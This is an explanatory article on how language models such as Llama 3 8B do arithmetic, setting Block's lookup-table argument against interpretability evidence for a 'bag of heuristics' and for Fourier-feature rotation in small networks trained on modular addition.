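# Heuristics or Algorithms: How Language Models Do Arithmetic, and Whether It Counts as Thinking

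## Lookup tables, algorithms and how researchers look inside a transformer

A large language model is a neural network that learns, from a very large body of text, to predict what comes next. Its developers don't program rules of arithmetic into it, yet when Llama 3 8B, a model that Meta released in 2024, receives the prompt "226 - 68 =", it correctly continues with "158". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's outputs from its internal workings, disagree about how the model gets from the prompt to the answer.

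Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced the answer to a "bag of heuristics", a large set of narrow rules. One unit, for instance, becomes active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and makes answers in that range a little more likely. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a mechanism that looks more orderly in the sister model Llama 3.1 8B, where 28 units in one layer together encode a sum as angles on several circles, much as the hands of a clock encode the time. Angles on circles sound more like a procedure than a collection of narrow rules does, but whether the two are really different is in dispute. Models with 8 billion parameters, the numbers set by training, are small and old compared with the leading systems of late 2026, and Feucht and colleagues say they cannot assume that their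 mechanism exists in other models.

The disagreement would matter little if only the answer counted. Whether only the answer counts is an older question from the philosophy of mind.

### Block's machine

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that people should ask whether a machine can pass for a person in typed conversation, instead of whether machines can think. His test can be turned into a definition, that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might type. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), tried to refute that definition by describing a machine that satisfies it but is plainly not intelligent.

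Two people could type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. Suppose a very large team writes them all out, keeps those in which the second speaker is always sensible, and records these on tape. To give the replies a consistent personality, the team might ask what Block's Aunt Bertha would have said. An interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine searches the tape for conversations that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B. The interrogator then types C. The machine searches for conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one, and types its fourth sentence. It continues this way until the hour is up. For a longer test, the team records longer conversations. Philosophers now call the machine Blockhead. *The Turing Test*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that they often present it as a knockdown objection to Turing's test.

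The machine has a sensible reply to every remark the interrogator could make, so it is intelligent by the definition Block is attacking. Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun beforehand and put it on the tape, and the machine only matched strings. Block adds in a footnote that the programmers are inessential, which matters for systems nobody wrote by hand. If the tape had come into being by cosmic accident, the machine would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would still be of the most elementary sort.

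He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the character of the internal information processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. On this view, two systems could behave identically in all actual and possible circumstances, yet only one of them might be intelligent. Psychologism does not require an intelligent system to work the way people do. Block imagines Martians who are our equals in conversation and science but whose minds run on different principles, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. He claims only that some kinds of processing disqualify a system. He says Blockhead lacks "richness" of processing, but admits that he cannot say much about what richness is. So his argument covers a pure lookup table but doesn't settle most cases between a table and a mind. He does mention one in-between design, which combines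 a small store of conversations with tricks like the keyword rules of the early chatbot ELIZA, and supposes that such tricks could save memory without making the machine any smarter.

Some dispute even the verdict on the pure table. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that an automatic procedure could in principle turn a working computer model of a mind into a table. The table would then be an optimised version of the model, and McDermott sees no reason to deny it any mental states we grant the model. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, objects on different grounds, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

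A more common objection is that the table would be too large to build. Block estimates that there are around 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a calculation by McDermott that a table covering 50 exchanges would have about 10²²²⁷⁸ nodes. Block replies that a definition has to hold in every logically possible case, so it doesn't matter whether anyone could build his machine.

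The complaint doesn't apply to arithmetic with small numbers. Nikankin and colleagues mostly used numbers from 0 to 300, which makes 90,601 pairs for each of the four basic operations, and a network with 8 billion parameters could plausibly hold a table of that size. Whether a language model does small sums as Blockhead would, by looking up the answers, is therefore a question of fact. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a deflationary view that treats language models in general as real-world approximations of Blockhead. The paper rejects this view because of what researchers have found inside the models, which is the kind of evidence that psychologism calls for.

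### Three ways to add two numbers

Take sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. There are 100 × 100 = 10,000 of them.

A lookup table pairs each possible input with its answer, so answering only requires finding the right entry. Here the table has 10,000 entries, one for each pair of numbers. For 47 + 38, the system finds 85 in the entry for that pair. It doesn't use any relation between the three numbers, and would return 12 if the entry contained 12 instead. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that any function with finitely many inputs can be written as a lookup table, and that a table has no answers for inputs it doesn't list, so a multiplication table up to 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12.

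An algorithm is a finite procedure whose steps yield the right answer for every input in a class, including inputs never seen before. Column addition is a familiar example. In 47 + 38, the units give 7 + 8 = 15. Because this sum is at least ten, the 5 stays in the units column and the 1 carries to the tens. The tens then give 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so the result is 85. The procedure needs only the rule for carrying and a small lookup table of the 100 sums of single digits, and it can also add fifty-digit numbers.

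A heuristic here is a narrow rule that responds to one pattern in the numbers and favours the answers that fit it. One rule might respond when the first number is in the forties and the second is in the thirties, and favour the answers from 70 to 88. Another might respond to the final digits 7 and 8, and favour answers that end in 5. Both rules favour 75 and 85. A third rule might respond to a first number from 45 to 54 and a second from 35 to 44, and favour the answers from 80 to 98. If each rule gives one point to every answer it favours, 85 gets three points and no other answer gets more than two. No single rule is enough to determine the answer, and the order in which the rules apply makes no difference. An unordered set of rules whose small contributions add up to an answer is called a bag of heuristics. It can handle new pairs of numbers, which a lookup table can't, but unlike an algorithm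 it isn't guaranteed to give the right answer, because the result depends on which rules it contains.

These categories are less distinct than their definitions suggest. A good enough bag of heuristics can be exact. For example, if one rule gives the last digit of a sum and another narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, the two rules together always determine the answer, because only one of those ten numbers has that last digit. On the 10,000 sums, a lookup table, column addition and a bag of heuristics this good would all give the same outputs. Millière and Buckner (2024) make the general point in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* that inputs and outputs alone are insufficient evidence about the mechanism that connects them. Testing a model on unfamiliar inputs can help distinguish the possible mechanisms, but the training data is so large that it is often hard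 to know which inputs are unfamiliar. The other approach is to examine the computations inside the network.

### The parts of a transformer

Llama 3 is a transformer, as are most current language models. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, the units that it reads and writes. Llama 3 has a single token for every whole number of up to three digits, so "226 - 68 =" becomes four tokens: 226, the minus sign, 68 and the equals sign. The input doesn't show that 226 is made up of the digits 2, 2 and 6. Column addition works on digits, so a network that used it would first have to recover them. Nikankin and colleagues warn that studying models that read numbers digit by digit might lead to different conclusions. The answer, 158, is also a single token, which the network has to produce in one pass, with no written working.

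At each token's position the network keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as two additions, which in simplified notation are:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the vector that enters the layer and h″ is the vector that leaves it. The formulas omit a normalisation step that rescales the vector. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, so the final vector is the initial vector plus 64 contributions, two from each layer.

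The attention part consists of heads. A head gives a weight to each position up to the current one and copies information from the heavily weighted positions into the current one. Only heads move information between positions. In the example, the prediction comes from the vector at the equals sign, the last position, so heads have to bring 226, the minus sign and 68 there.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron), or feed-forward layer, works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, roughly 14,000 per layer in Llama 3 8B. Each neuron n has an input vector kₙ and an output vector vₙ. If x is the vector that the layer reads, the neuron's activation is aₙ = σ(kₙ · x), where the product kₙ · x measures how well x matches the input vector and σ is a nonlinear function, in the simplest case one that turns negative values into zero. The layer's output is the sum of all the output vectors, each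 in proportion to its neuron's activation:

MLP(x) = Σₙ aₙvₙ = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

The older open models GPT-J and Pythia work like this. In Llama 3 a neuron has two input vectors and multiplies what they yield, aₙ = σ(gₙ · x) × (uₙ · x), but the sum has the same form. (Some researchers read each neuron as a stored pair of key and value.)

At the end, the network converts the last position's vector into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and the logits into probabilities. Because the layers build this vector by addition, a neuron's direct effect on the answer is easy to isolate. Its output vector raises some logits and lowers others, in proportion to its activation. Small effects can add up quickly. If ten neurons each raise the logit of 158 by 0.3 relative to that of 157, together they raise it by 3, and because probabilities depend on the exponentials of logits, the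 odds of 158 against 157 increase about twentyfold. A neuron can also affect the answer indirectly, when later layers use its output, but these effects are harder to trace.

### Information that is present and information that the model uses

Researchers can look for information inside a network by training a probe, a small separate classifier that predicts some property from the residual stream at one layer and position. Nikankin and colleagues trained linear probes to pick the correct answer out of 1,000 possibilities. The probes were accurate only at the final position, and only from layer 16 onwards.

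A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. The right apparatus might recover the word from the ripples, yet nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. In one experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), for example, a probe on a model's last layer recovered the correct answer in 74% of the trials in which the model had chosen a wrong one, compared with about 2% by chance.

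In arithmetic, a probe can recover a structure that the model does not use to calculate the answer. Llama 3.1 8B represents the months on a circle, and a probe at the word "August" recovers that circle easily. Feucht and colleagues found that the model works out the month six months after August by computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 into February, rather than by moving round the circle. Probes can also miss activity that affects the answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in image models that count objects, altering certain activity in the middle layers changed the count even though probes recovered little about the count from that activity.

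To learn what a network uses, researchers have to intervene. In ablation, they switch a component off by setting its activity to zero or to its average over many prompts, then see what the model can no longer do. Using the average disrupts the model less, since it removes what is specific to the prompt but keeps the usual level of activity. When Feucht and colleagues set their 28 neurons to zero, accuracy on addition fell from 95% to 24%. When they kept those 28 and set every other neuron in the same layer to zero, it fell only to 86%. Within that layer, then, the model depends heavily on these neurons and can nearly manage with them alone. A small drop after ablation does not prove that a component was unused, because other components sometimes take over the work of the missing one.

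Activation patching replaces a component's activity with activity from another prompt. Nikankin and colleagues ran the model on a second prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and stored the activity of its components. Then they ran "226 - 68 =" and swapped in the stored activity at a single component. If that component helps to decide the answer, the probability of 158 should fall or that of 38 should rise. Their measure of the effect is

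E = ½ [ (P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158) ]

where P is a probability before the swap and P\* the same probability after it. They averaged E over many prompts, separately for each component.

The components with large effects are candidates for the circuit, the subset of the network that carries out the task. To check whether a proposed circuit is complete enough, the researchers set everything outside it to its average activity and measure how much of the model's performance survives. They call the result faithfulness:

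F = (NL(circuit) − NL(nothing)) / (NL(whole model) − NL(nothing))

NL is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token, and "nothing" means the model with every component set to its average. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 means it does no better than the averages. Nikankin and colleagues report 0.96 for Llama 3 8B, averaged over the four operations. The ratio of logits is a stand-in for accuracy, and the model answers all the prompts correctly, so the score can't be used to explain how errors arise. The score also measures only where the computation happens. A table, a bag of rules and an exact algorithm could each occupy the same components and score 0.96, so telling them apart requires examining what the individual neurons respond to and what they output.

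## The heuristics account: many narrow neurons that add up to an answer

Nikankin and colleagues presented the most detailed case for a bag of heuristics in 2025 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. They examined Llama 3 8B, the larger Llama 3 70B, and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, none of which received extra training in arithmetic. Every prompt was a bare arithmetic problem such as "226 - 68 =", with no worked examples before it. The prompts covered all four basic operations, and division ignored the remainder, so 45 ÷ 4 gives 11. To find the components behind correct answers, the researchers used only prompts that the model answered correctly.

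That filter removes little from Llama 3 8B, which gets 97% of the additions and 84% of the multiplications right. It removes most additions and subtractions for Pythia-6.9B (30% and 4% correct) and GPT-J (23% and 9%), so the findings on those operations explain a minority of these two models' answers. Nikankin and colleagues give most of their detail for Llama 3 8B and report similar results for the other three models.

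### From the whole model to 3,200 neurons

Activation patching showed that very few attention heads matter, with six enough for addition, subtraction and division, and twenty for multiplication. Three heads serve all four operations. One copies the first number to the final position, another the operation sign, and the third the second number. When the researchers blocked earlier heads from writing to the positions these three copy from, the circuit performed as well as before. Each of the three therefore seems to carry information about a single token, and the model seems to first bring the two numbers together at the equals sign, about halfway through the network. This is also where probes can first detect the answer. The full circuit, which consists of these few heads and all the feed-forward layers, has a faithfulness of 0.96, though its lowest score is 0.90, on multiplication.

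The first feed-forward layer processes each number before any of these heads have moved it, and its neurons detect simple properties of that number. One neuron responds to numbers near 17 or 170, another to numbers above 100, and another to numbers that end in 8. Later layers can then use these properties.

Nikankin and colleagues next patched individual neurons in the second half of the network and ranked them by effect. Faithfulness stayed high when they kept only the top 200 in each layer, about 1.5%, and set the rest to their average activity. Over 16 layers, that is 3,200 neurons for each operation.

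They also report that roughly 45% of each operation's important neurons are unique to it, so they treat the four operations as four circuits. That figure is probably too high. It appears to come from an average overlap of 54% between the sets for two operations, where overlap is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. Two sets of 3,200 neurons with that overlap have about 2,240 in common, so two operations would share about 70% of their important neurons on average.

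### What the neurons respond to

To find out what a neuron does, the researchers measured its activation for every pair of numbers and mapped the results with one number on each axis. Many maps showed recognisable patterns, such as diagonal bands, stripes or grids. The researchers then multiplied the neuron's output vector by the matrix that turns the model's final state into logits, a method called the logit lens, to see which answers the neuron promotes. One multiplication neuron in layer 30 responds to multiples of 13, and the ten numbers it promotes most (585, 936, 546, 637 and so on) are all multiples of 13.

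From such maps they drew up five types of heuristic.

| Type | When the neuron responds | Example from Llama 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Range | One of the numbers, or the result, lies in an interval | An addition neuron for results from 240 to 270, which favours 254, 255 and 253 most |
| Residue | One of the numbers, or the result, leaves a certain remainder | A subtraction neuron for results divisible by 8 |
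| Digit pattern | Certain digits stand in certain places | A multiplication neuron for second numbers below 100 that end in 1 |
| Identical operands | The two numbers are equal | A subtraction neuron that favours 0 |
| Several results | The result is one of two to four unrelated numbers (division only) | A division neuron for the results 1, 2, 7 and 8 |

These heuristics can be direct or indirect. In a direct heuristic, the neuron's activation depends on both numbers and its output vector favours answers that fit, as with the neuron for results from 240 to 270. In an indirect heuristic, the activation depends on only one number, and the output vector often has no visible connection to the answer. For example, the neuron for second numbers ending in 1 favours 844, 848 and 873. Nikankin and colleagues think indirect heuristics supply information to later layers.

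A program labels the neurons automatically. Suppose the candidate rule is "the result of the subtraction lies between 150 and 180". With operands from 0 to 300, exactly 4,216 subtractions fit it. The program takes that many subtractions, choosing those to which the neuron contributes most, and counts how many fit the rule. If the share is at least 0.6, the neuron gets the label. For direct heuristics, a neuron's contribution is its activation multiplied by the logit that its output vector gives to the correct answer; for indirect ones, it is the activation alone. A neuron can get several labels.

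By this method, 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation received at least one label, but a label is stronger evidence for some rules than for others. About half of all prompts have an even first number, so a neuron whose activity had nothing to do with evenness would score about 0.5 on the rule "the first number is even", not far below the threshold of 0.6. An unrelated neuron would score only about 0.1 on "the result ends in 8", so a match there is much stronger evidence. The researchers had no independent record of what each neuron does, so they chose the threshold by checking matches by hand and balancing false labels against missed ones.

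### How rules could single out 158

Nikankin and colleagues suggest that a model produces the answer to "226 - 68 =" because many neurons each slightly raise that answer's logit. The tally below illustrates the idea. Its first rule belongs to a real neuron in layer 24. The other three are of a type the researchers found, but the selection of rules and the equal weights are invented to keep the example short.

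The first rule favours results from 150 to 180, a range of 31 candidates. Both 226 and 68 are even, so a second rule favours even results, and 16 of the 31 are even. When divided by 5, 226 leaves a remainder of 1 and 68 leaves a remainder of 3, so their difference must leave a remainder of 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 satisfy all three rules. When divided by 3, 226 leaves a remainder of 1 and 68 leaves a remainder of 2, so their difference must leave a remainder of 2. Of the three remaining candidates, only 158 does.

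The network adds contributions and never strikes a candidate off a list, so a number that breaks one rule keeps its points from the others:

| Rule | 158 | 168 | 188 | 157 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Even | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Leaves 3 when divided by 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Leaves 2 when divided by 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Only 158 gets four points. Without the last rule, it would tie with 168 and 178, and without the first, it would tie with 188 and several others. A model with hundreds of overlapping rules would depend less on any single rule, since other rules could break the tie.

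The tally doesn't explain how the network produces each neuron's activity, because a label such as "result between 150 and 180" describes only when the neuron is active. A person can check that 158 is in that range because they already have the result, but a neuron in layer 24 has to respond to the range using what earlier layers computed from 226 and 68. Sometimes a property of the result is easy to infer from the operands, as when two even numbers have an even difference.

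### Removing the rules

Nikankin and colleagues ran two ablation experiments to test whether the model depends on the neurons they had labelled.

In the first, they took one rule at a time, set all the neurons with that label to zero, and tested the model on 100 prompts that fit the rule and 100 that didn't. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95% on the prompts that fit, and by less on the others. Most answers stayed correct. The researchers say this is because some neurons don't respond to every prompt their label covers, and because each prompt also fits several other rules, whose neurons still raise the correct answer.

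The second experiment took one prompt at a time. For "226 - 68 =", the researchers would list every rule that 226, 68 and 158 satisfy, then switch off the neurons that best match those rules, up to a fixed number per layer. As a control, they switched off the same number of neurons, chosen at random from those matching rules that the prompt does not satisfy. In all four models, accuracy fell much further when they switched off the neurons matching the prompt than in the control, and the difference was largest in the two Llama models.

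This second result is the best evidence for the heuristics account, because the labels alone predicted which neurons a particular sum depends on. The experiment has two weaknesses. First, the control used the same number of neurons but chose them at random, while the targeted neurons were the clearest examples of their rules and might simply have stronger effects. Second, any neuron that is active on a prompt and pushes towards the right answer will matter for that prompt, whatever larger mechanism it belongs to. The experiment shows that the model's answers depend on the labelled neurons, which is a strong result, but it doesn't show that those neurons work independently of one another.

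### Errors and training

A bag of heuristics could fail because it has too few rules for a given sum, or because its rules contribute too little to the correct answer. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama 3 8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. On average, the wrong ones had more associated heuristic neurons, which counts against the first explanation. The neurons' total contribution to the correct answer's logit was, on average, slightly higher for the prompts that the model answered correctly. This favours the second explanation, but only weakly, because the difference was small and each group had only 50 prompts.

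They also asked whether Pythia-6.9B used some other mechanism for arithmetic earlier in training, before heuristics replaced it. The model's developers had published copies from many points in training, and the researchers examined those from step 23,000, the first they considered good at arithmetic, to step 143,000, the last. The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually. At each earlier point, the neurons that would remain at the end of training accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' total effect, so the ones that later disappeared mattered less. Switching off 25 heuristic neurons per layer that fit the prompt brought accuracy close to zero at every stage.

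This makes it unlikely that another mechanism produced most of Pythia's correct answers after step 23,000, but it is still unclear what happened before then. Pythia is also a poor model for studying this question, because even its final version gets most additions and nearly all subtractions wrong. Its training history wouldn't show whether a model that is good at arithmetic acquires a better method late in training.

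*Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2026), which examined how models learn to multiply longer numbers, offers some independent support. The models soon get the first and last digits of the product right but struggle with the middle ones. The digits they learn first are those that can be guessed well from the fewest input digits. Collecting shortcuts, easy ones first, would explain this pattern, whereas learning long multiplication as a procedure would not obviously produce it.

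### The same sums in words and code

In ordinary use, arithmetic is more likely to appear inside a story or a program than as a bare sum, and a collection of narrow rules might work for only one way of writing a calculation. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested this in Llama 3 8B and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B and 1B by writing each calculation in symbols, as Python code and as a word problem. Llama 3 8B solved 75% of a set of multiplications in symbols, 97% in code and 65% in words, so the format clearly affects performance.

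For each format, the researchers ranked neurons by their effect, much as Nikankin and colleagues had done, and took the neurons common to all three rankings. Agreement was greatest for the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and declined further down the rankings. When the researchers kept only the shared neurons in the later layers, circuits of roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer came close to full performance on addition and subtraction. When they switched off only the shared neurons, performance collapsed, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect.

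They then looked for problems that the model solved in one format but failed in another. During the failed attempt, they gave the shared neurons the activity they had in the successful one. Doing this for about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication. Doing the same with random neurons corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats use the same circuit, which sometimes ends up in the wrong state.

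The transplant's 97% result is less informative than it looks because these neurons are in the layers that produce the answer. Copying their activity from a successful run to a failed one comes close to copying the answer itself. The result confirms that the shared neurons control the output in every format, but it doesn't show whether the failure began in them or in earlier layers that processed the story or code incorrectly.

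The evidence is mixed on a stricter question, whether each neuron follows the same rule in all three formats. Naganna and colleagues used the same labelling method with the same threshold of 0.6. In Llama 3 8B, an average of only 31% of the labelled neurons had exactly the same types of rule in symbols, code and words, with 54% for addition and 20% for multiplication. Shuffling the labels at random gives between 1% and 5%, so chance doesn't explain the agreement, and the labels for any two formats overlap considerably. But about a quarter of the shared addition neurons and 45% of the shared division neurons matched no rule at all. Some of the disagreement may be noise from neurons that score close to 0.6. If it isn't, a fixed rule only approximately describes what a neuron does when its labels differ between formats.

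### A board game with the same explanation

The phrase "bag of heuristics" had appeared a few months before the arithmetic paper, in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a July 2024 interim report on a very different network. Othello-GPT is a transformer with 8 layers and 25 million parameters. It was trained on sequences of random legal moves in the board game Othello to predict which moves are legal, without being given the rules. Earlier researchers had found that it keeps track of the board internally, and the report examined how it does this.

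Its tentative explanation was that the model uses many independent rules, each limited to a small part of the board. One rule is that if a player has just moved to square A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. The rule is wrong in some positions, and later layers correct the errors. Other neurons detect legal moves. A move in Othello is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and one of the player's own, and there are 1,036 arrangements that make some move legal. Neurons in three layers recognised 75% of these arrangements almost without error.

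The report could not rule out that the network had also learned a compact algorithm, and it noted that Othello-GPT may be so large for its task that it can memorize many rules. Switching off a typical neuron of this kind in the middle layers lowered the probability of the move in question by only 1.5 percentage points.

Later work partly supports the guess. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), Singh, Wen and colleagues fitted a small decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to each neuron. The trees gave a good description of 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. Singh and colleagues think the others take part in computations that are more spread out or don't follow rules. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025) found that a specific theory about how the feed-forward layers work out which pieces change colour was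 false. The author counts this as mild evidence against the idea that neurons follow readable rules.

Othello is also an easier case for heuristics than arithmetic. A move is legal if at least one of a fixed list of arrangements is present, so even a carefully written program would have to check them all, and a network with one detector for each arrangement would be exactly right. A reader who commented on the report doubted that a transformer of this size could do anything much more algorithmic. Nikankin and colleagues similarly say that heuristics can be enough for predicting legal moves, but that no single heuristic is likely to work for all the possible results of a sum, which makes it more surprising to find a model using them for arithmetic.

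### Neither algorithm nor memorization

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that language models do arithmetic with "neither robust algorithms nor memorization". The claim about memorization is well supported, at least if memorization means storing the answer to each problem. The neuron for results from 150 to 180 covers thousands of subtractions, and the model needs many such neurons to answer any one of them. The researchers do call the rules themselves memorized, and place the mechanism somewhere between memorization and a robust algorithm.

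The claim that the model uses no single algorithm is harder to establish. Nikankin and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B makes mistakes a genuine algorithm would not, and that they found no sign of a single procedure behind the rules. They write only that models "may not be employing a single, cohesive algorithm" in the body of the paper, but go further on their project page and call another, algorithm-based mechanism unlikely. The experiments support the weaker wording better. They show that individual neurons follow narrow patterns and that the model needs these neurons, but a search for one-neuron rules isn't designed to find organisation among neurons.

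Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that people chose the categories. The 9% of neurons without a label may follow patterns nobody has thought to look for. The grid of possible rules is also coarse, so a neuron that responds when the second number is from 105 to 205 gets the label "100 to 200".

The same neurons can look more orderly when sorted into different categories. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) sorted neurons by the digit of the answer that they help to produce, using three-digit sums without carries. In Llama 3 8B, they ran 347 + 231 = 578 and replaced the activity of the "units" neurons with their activity from 261 + 512 = 773. The intended result was 573, with only the last digit changed. Such swaps produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 69% for the hundreds. Among individual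 neurons, the researchers found the familiar heuristics, but grouped by digit. A neuron for even results was in the units group, and one for results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristics may be fragments of circuits that handle one digit each, which would make them more organized than the name "bag of heuristics" implies. However, their analysis of individual neurons was small and informal, and their groups are not sparse. The average group in Llama 3 8B contains 60% of the neurons in a layer.

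The other limit is that all four models treat a multi-digit number as a single token. A model that writes one digit at a time has a different task, because it can compute the later digits after writing the first. Baeumel and colleagues studied one such model, Gemma 2 9B, and found a large group of neurons for the digit about to be written, a smaller one for the next digit, and none for the one after that. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) studied a newer one, Gemma 4 12B, on sums with results up to 99, and reports that it already holds information about the second digit when it is about to write the first. Neither study tested whether a bag of heuristics like the one in Llama 3 produces these digits, so the evidence for the account comes mainly from models that treat each number as a single token.

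Earlier work found evidence that models add using Fourier features, which encode numbers as positions on circles. Nikankin and colleagues regard this as a partial view, because many other features and rules contribute to the answer. But some of the rules could be what a periodic code looks like when researchers examine it one neuron at a time.

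## The algorithm account in small networks: modular addition by rotation

The idea that networks add with periodic codes comes from models far smaller than Llama 3 and trained on little besides arithmetic. The usual task is modular addition, where numbers wrap round at a fixed modulus as hours do on a clock, so that 10 + 3 = 1 when the modulus is 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used a modulus of 113 and worked out in detail how a trained network solves the task. With that modulus, 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 113.

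Their network is a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons. It reads three tokens, the two numbers and an equals sign. As in Llama 3, each number has its own token, so 13 starts out no closer to 12 than to 90. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on a random 30% of them, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest. Training lasted 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training set.

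The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on sums outside the training set, as a lookup table of the training sums would. Its accuracy on those other sums stayed low for thousands of epochs, then rose to nearly 100% around epoch 10,000. Researchers call this delayed jump from memorizing to generalizing "grokking". Alethea Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022. According to Beckmann and Queloz, one researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before leaving on vacation.

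### Adding by rotation

Suppose the numbers 0 to 112 are spaced evenly round a circle, about 3.19° apart. Then 55 lies at 175.2° and 71 at 226.2°. The two angles add up to 401.4°, or one full turn plus 41.4°, and 13 lies at 41.4°. Wrapping round needs no extra step, because a full turn leads back to the start.

The network represents a number a by the coordinates of a point on a circle, cos(wa) and sin(wa), rather than by the angle wa itself. Here w = 2πk/113, and k is a whole number called the frequency. The numbers go round the circle k times, so when k = 41, neighbouring numbers are 130.6° apart. The pair of coordinates is a Fourier feature with period 113/k, the distance after which it repeats.

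To get from the coordinates of a and b to those of their sum, the network uses two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

At k = 1, the coordinates of 55 are (−0.997, 0.083) and those of 71 are (−0.692, −0.722). The first identity gives 0.69 + 0.06 = 0.75 and the second gives −0.06 + 0.72 = 0.66. The point (0.75, 0.66) is the position of 13.

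The network then has to score every candidate answer c. A third identity measures how close c is to the sum:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The result is 1 if c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise. Since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed for each candidate, the output weights can store them, and the step is a weighted sum of two numbers the network already has.

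A perfectly precise network would need only one frequency, but the margin between the right answer and the closest wrong ones is tiny. At k = 1, the wrong answer 12 is only 3.19° from 13, so it scores 0.998, while 13 scores 1. At k = 41, 12 is much further away and scores about −0.65, but 2 and 24 are now next to 13 and score 0.998. Changing the frequency only reorders the numbers round the circle, so two wrong answers always sit next to 13 and score 0.998.

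The network gets round this by adding the scores from several frequencies:

logit(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Here αₖ is the weight of each frequency. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table shows the scores these frequencies give to four candidate answers for 55 + 71, with all weights set to 1 for simplicity and totals calculated before rounding.

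| Frequency k | 13 | 12 | 21 | 29 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

Only 13 scores high at every frequency. The next-highest totals, for 29 and 110, are just over half of 13's. Multiplying all the weights by a constant can make this gap in logits as large as necessary.

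### Evidence that the network works this way

Nanda and colleagues found each step in the network's weights and activations. Its table of number vectors has substantial components at only six frequencies, and later parts of the network use five of them. The products in the identities are harder to compute because the network mostly adds. Attention can supply some of them, since a head multiplies what it copies by an attention weight, and in this network both depend on the input numbers. Two of the four heads compute products this way, each at one frequency, while the other two only make the number vectors larger. Of the 512 neurons, 433 each closely follow a formula made of sines and cosines of a and b, and their products, at a single frequency. The weights from the neurons to the logits reduce almost entirely to ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies.

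To check that the network uses these waves, the researchers ran ablations and measured the change in loss, a measure of error that is close to zero when the network gives nearly all the probability to the right answer. The loss rose sharply when they removed any one of the five frequencies from the logits, but fell by 70% when they removed everything except those five, which suggests that the rest is noise. When they erased the ten directions from the neurons' activity, the network did worse than random guessing.

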